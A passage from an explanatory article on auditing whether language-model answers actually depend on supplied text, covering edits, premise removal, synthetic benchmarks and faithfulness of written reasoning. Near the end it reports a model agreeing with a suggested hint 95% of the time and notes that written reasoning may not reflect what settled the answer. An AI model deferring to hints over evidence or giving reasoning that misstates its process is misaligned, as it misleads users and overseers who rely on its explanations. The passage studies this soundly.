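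The 55% isn't an upper limit either. It leaves out 357 correct answers, and the model may have used the text for many of them. In 117 cases the text was sufficient but the answer didn't follow the edit, perhaps because the model detected that the new fact was false. In the other 240 the text was insufficient, but it may still have supplied part of the answer.

Some of the 200 gains may be due to chance, because there were also 50 losses. If the text never misled the model, the losses must come from random variation between runs, which should produce about as many gains as losses on questions where the text makes no difference. About 50 of the gains would then be luck, leaving 150, or 19% of the correct answers. Only 30 gained answers lacked sufficient knowledge, so at least 20 of the lucky ones would be among the other 170, whose share of the correct answers would fall from 21% to 19% or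 less. If the text caused the losses, most of the gains may be real. A second run without the text would help to show which explanation is right.

### From a rate to a single answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of runs with the text and 50% of runs without it. In one run with the text, the model answers correctly. How likely is it that the model would have been wrong in that run without the text?

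*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) calls this the *probability of necessity* and, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, notes that in general we can determine only a range for it. *WorldKernel* (2026) works through a case with these same percentages. If the text never turns a right answer into a wrong one, then out of every 70 correct answers with the text, 50 would have been correct anyway and 20 would not, so the probability is 20/70, or 29%. If success with the text is unrelated to success without it, the probability is 50%. It could be as high as 71% if the text makes some right answers wrong while correcting others. More runs would measure the 70% and the 50% more precisely, but they wouldn't narrow this range.

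Running the model again without the supplied text doesn't exactly replay the original run, because the random choices also change. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer the random noise behind a given output and hold it fixed while something else changes. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities could try this by removing the supplied text. But the result would depend partly on how the auditor assumes noise is turned into words, since procedures that give the same probabilities can still give different results for what a particular run would have produced without the text.

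The uncertainty is small when the text makes a large difference. If the model is right 95% of the time with the text and 10% without it, then between 89% and 95% of the correct answers it gives with the text depend on the text. An auditor can fairly say that a particular one of those answers did.

### What an edit can prove

The 273 answers that changed to match an edit show that the model can use the relevant fact from the text instead of its memory. They don't prove that the model took its original answer from the text, because its memory alone may have been enough. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises the same problem for experiments inside the network. Changing an internal signal may switch the answer from memory to the text, but the unaltered model may not use that signal to choose between them.

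An edit can also affect a model just by making the text odd. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that judge whether a set of passages contains a complete chain of facts. To break a chain, they changed the linking name in the later passage. In the *Parasite* example, one passage would name Bong Joon-ho as the director while the other would give somebody else's birth year.

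They then tried a scorer that rated each passage separately, using only how probable its wording was. This scorer could not have followed any chain, yet it ranked the intact set above the broken one almost every time, with a score of 0.997 (0.5 is chance). The 11 systems tested scored between 0.732 and 0.998. A near-perfect score on this test is therefore not evidence that a system followed the chain.

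Han and colleagues added a control that changes the name in both passages, which edits the text but keeps the chain intact. An auditor can use the same control on answers. The new answer also matters, because a refusal after an edit may be caused by the odd wording, whereas a model that gives the exact year the auditor inserted must have read that year.

Auditors also need to repeat these tests when the model changes, because accuracy is a poor guide to the results. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer questions about scientific papers. The small model wrote its own answers while a larger model guided it word by word. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.4%. But when the researchers edited a paper to support a different answer, the trained model kept 35.8% of its originally correct answers, up from 20.1% before training.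 The increase was about 20 percentage points on questions where the untrained model most favoured the original answer without seeing the paper, and about 5 where it favoured that answer least.

Training on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question brought the 35.8% down to 25.9%, and accuracy was still 51.9%.

### Removing one premise at a time

An answer can depend on the supplied text even if the model never combined the facts properly. Suppose the text about *Parasite* contains only one birth year. A model could copy that year without checking whose it is. Its answer would be wrong without the text and would change to match an edited year, so the model would pass both tests in the invented audit.

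To test for this, an auditor can remove only the passage that names the director. If the model still gives the right year, it didn't need that passage.

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, did this with three current models. For each question that a model answered correctly with the full text, they removed the needed facts one at a time and calculated

removals that made the answer wrong ÷ needed facts tested.

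Each question's score is the fraction of its required facts that the model fails without. If a question needs three facts and the model fails without two of them, its score is 2/3. The average score was 27.4% on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA.

Each HotpotQA question needs facts from two articles. These were removed one article at a time, so a question scores at least 50% if either removal changes the answer. The average score of 16.6% therefore means that at least two thirds of the correct answers did not change after either removal. Removing both articles' facts together might still have changed many of them.

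Some of these answers probably came from memory. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that have learned to associate the first item in a chain directly with the last. It reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts were removed.

Tao and colleagues rebuilt the MuSiQue questions to block shortcuts. They gave the people and things new names, split some facts into parts, and added complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is in the Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in the West Museum. Because the text mentions two museums, a model asked where the son's manuscript is can't answer by picking out the only museum.

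They tested the changes separately on 73 questions. The table gives averages for the three models. The two middle rows with competing chains differ in how closely each wrong chain had to match the right one.

| Version of the questions | Accuracy with full text | Removals that made a correct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| New names and rewritten facts | 93.0% | 57.9% |
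| Also with looser competing chains | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Also with stricter competing chains | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| With both kinds of competing chain | 82.8% | 91.3% |

The new names should have made memory nearly useless, yet the models still answered correctly in about 42% of the cases where a premise was removed. They could probably infer the answer from the remaining text, as they could if it mentioned only one museum. A correct answer after a premise is removed therefore doesn't establish that the model remembered the missing fact.

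On the full set of 790 rebuilt questions, 94.4% of removals made a correct answer wrong. The competing chains may account for some of that. Removing the sentence about Evan's son while leaving the nephew's chain complete takes away a reason for the right answer and leaves a plausible wrong answer in the text. The test is therefore a good way to tell whether the model needed the sentence to choose between the museums, but the same model might have answered correctly without it in an ordinary text.

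Removing other background text of similar length left 90% to 93% of correct answers intact, so shortening the text does not fully explain the effect. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows whether an answer stays correct after a fact is removed, not whether the model used that fact internally.

### Changing one premise at a time

Substitution can test each written step as well as the final answer. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 50 logic problems with made-up categories. For example, "Alex is a wumpus" and "every wumpus is a tumpus" together imply that Alex is a tumpus. If an auditor replaces "tumpus" with a new word throughout the premises, the conclusion should change to use the new word.

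The test detected all 150 dependencies in which a premise determines the category in the conclusion. But Nakamura also reports that in 66% of correctly solved problems, at least one step did not respond to a premise it needed, and calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning".

That label is too harsh. All of these cases involved premises that introduce an individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus". If the auditor replaces "wumpus" everywhere, Alex is still a tumpus, so a model that reasons perfectly should give the same conclusion. Nakamura acknowledges this as a blind spot of the test. (An earlier version of the study gave 28% for the same problems, before Nakamura corrected the substitutions and the matching of written steps to the proof.)

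To test the premise about Alex, an auditor has to change that premise alone. If the new premise puts Alex in an unrelated category, the old conclusion no longer follows. Nakamura also tried changing words in single premises. This detected more of the real dependencies but produced more false positives, because one broken step changes all the steps after it.

### Supplying facts that must be joined

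Another approach is to write questions that no single supplied fact can answer. In 2019, Mitra and colleagues built a set of such questions about parents, grandparents and siblings from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. The supplied sentences stated only who was whose parent, so a model had to combine two of them to name a grandparent.

With these sentences, BERT's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 91.2%, and RoBERTa's from 78.4% to 93.4%. Most of the remaining errors were on grandparents and siblings. Mitra and colleagues concluded that the models could both memorise facts and combine them.

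The answer options make both conclusions doubtful. Each question had four first names, and the wrong ones differed from the right one by only a letter or two. For the grandparent of a man called John Radcliffe, the options were John, Johan, Johni and Joan. A model could do better than the 25% expected from guessing by choosing the most ordinary name. With the supplied sentences, it could do better still by choosing the only option that appeared in them, here John, without working out who was whose grandparent. Using other members of the family as the wrong options would have made a much better test.

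*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by generating a new fictional world for each evaluation. A program creates family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies, and writes a short article about each person. The articles give only immediate relations, so finding a nephew takes two steps and finding a second cousin takes five. One question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. The questions are not multiple choice, and a logic program works out every correct answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 did much worse as the number of steps and articles grew.

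Tests on invented subjects don't show what a model does when it already knows the answer. SynthWorlds, as described in *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), compares a set of questions about real things with a set that has the same structure but fictional names. A higher score on the real set suggests that the model is getting help from memory, although the unfamiliar names may also be harder to keep track of.

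An auditor can also check the intermediate answers. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-step questions with an answer for every step. If a model gets the final answer right but a step wrong, it may have taken a shortcut. Getting every step right shows that the model could have followed the chain, but doesn't prove that it did.

### Written reasoning as evidence of use

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a quotation from the supplied text in that reasoning does not prove that the model used the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the input to the answer. Information can pass through the written reasoning, or it can affect the answer directly. The reasoning may contain everything needed for the answer in either case.

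Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual reasoning steps affected a model's answer. They cut the reasoning off before and after a step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one step of a geometry problem, the model suggested rechecking the setup, and in another it questioned the coordinates of a point. The two steps read much alike, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

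It was hard to judge from the text alone which steps mattered, especially when the answer was correct. Du and colleagues trained language models to identify these steps. Among the 0.5% of steps that the models rated most important, 55% to 60% did matter in responses with a wrong final answer, but only 8% to 16% did in responses with a correct one. Audits that rely on the text alone may therefore be unreliable for correct answers, though most of the work used small models on maths problems with no supplied documents.

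The measure shows whether a step changed the model's chance of reaching the answer. A logically necessary step may have no measured effect if the model would write an equivalent step almost every time, because its chance of reaching the answer is already high before the step appears.

One of their experiments is closer to an audit of supplied knowledge. They asked a small model whether people who described a conflict were in the wrong, with and without a hint suggesting an answer. At least one reasoning step clearly changed the likely answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. When given the hint, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and in most cases the answer was probably nearly settled before the model wrote its first step. Supplied knowledge could also settle an answer this early, so reasoning that has no effect on the answer is not evidence that the model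 ignored the supplied text.

Written reasoning can be more useful for explaining failures. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a search agent retrieved a document naming a man's parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, then wrote that there was no information about Louisa Goldman's husband. The model had received the document, so the auditor can look for a reading error rather than a search failure.

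An auditor can test whether the reasoning affects a particular answer by changing a fact partway through the written reasoning, leaving the question and the supplied text unchanged, and letting the model finish. If the text gives a director's birth year as 1969 and the altered reasoning gives it as 1959, an answer of 1959 shows that the model can take the year from its reasoning. An answer of 1969 is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have checked the reasoning against the text and corrected the mistake.
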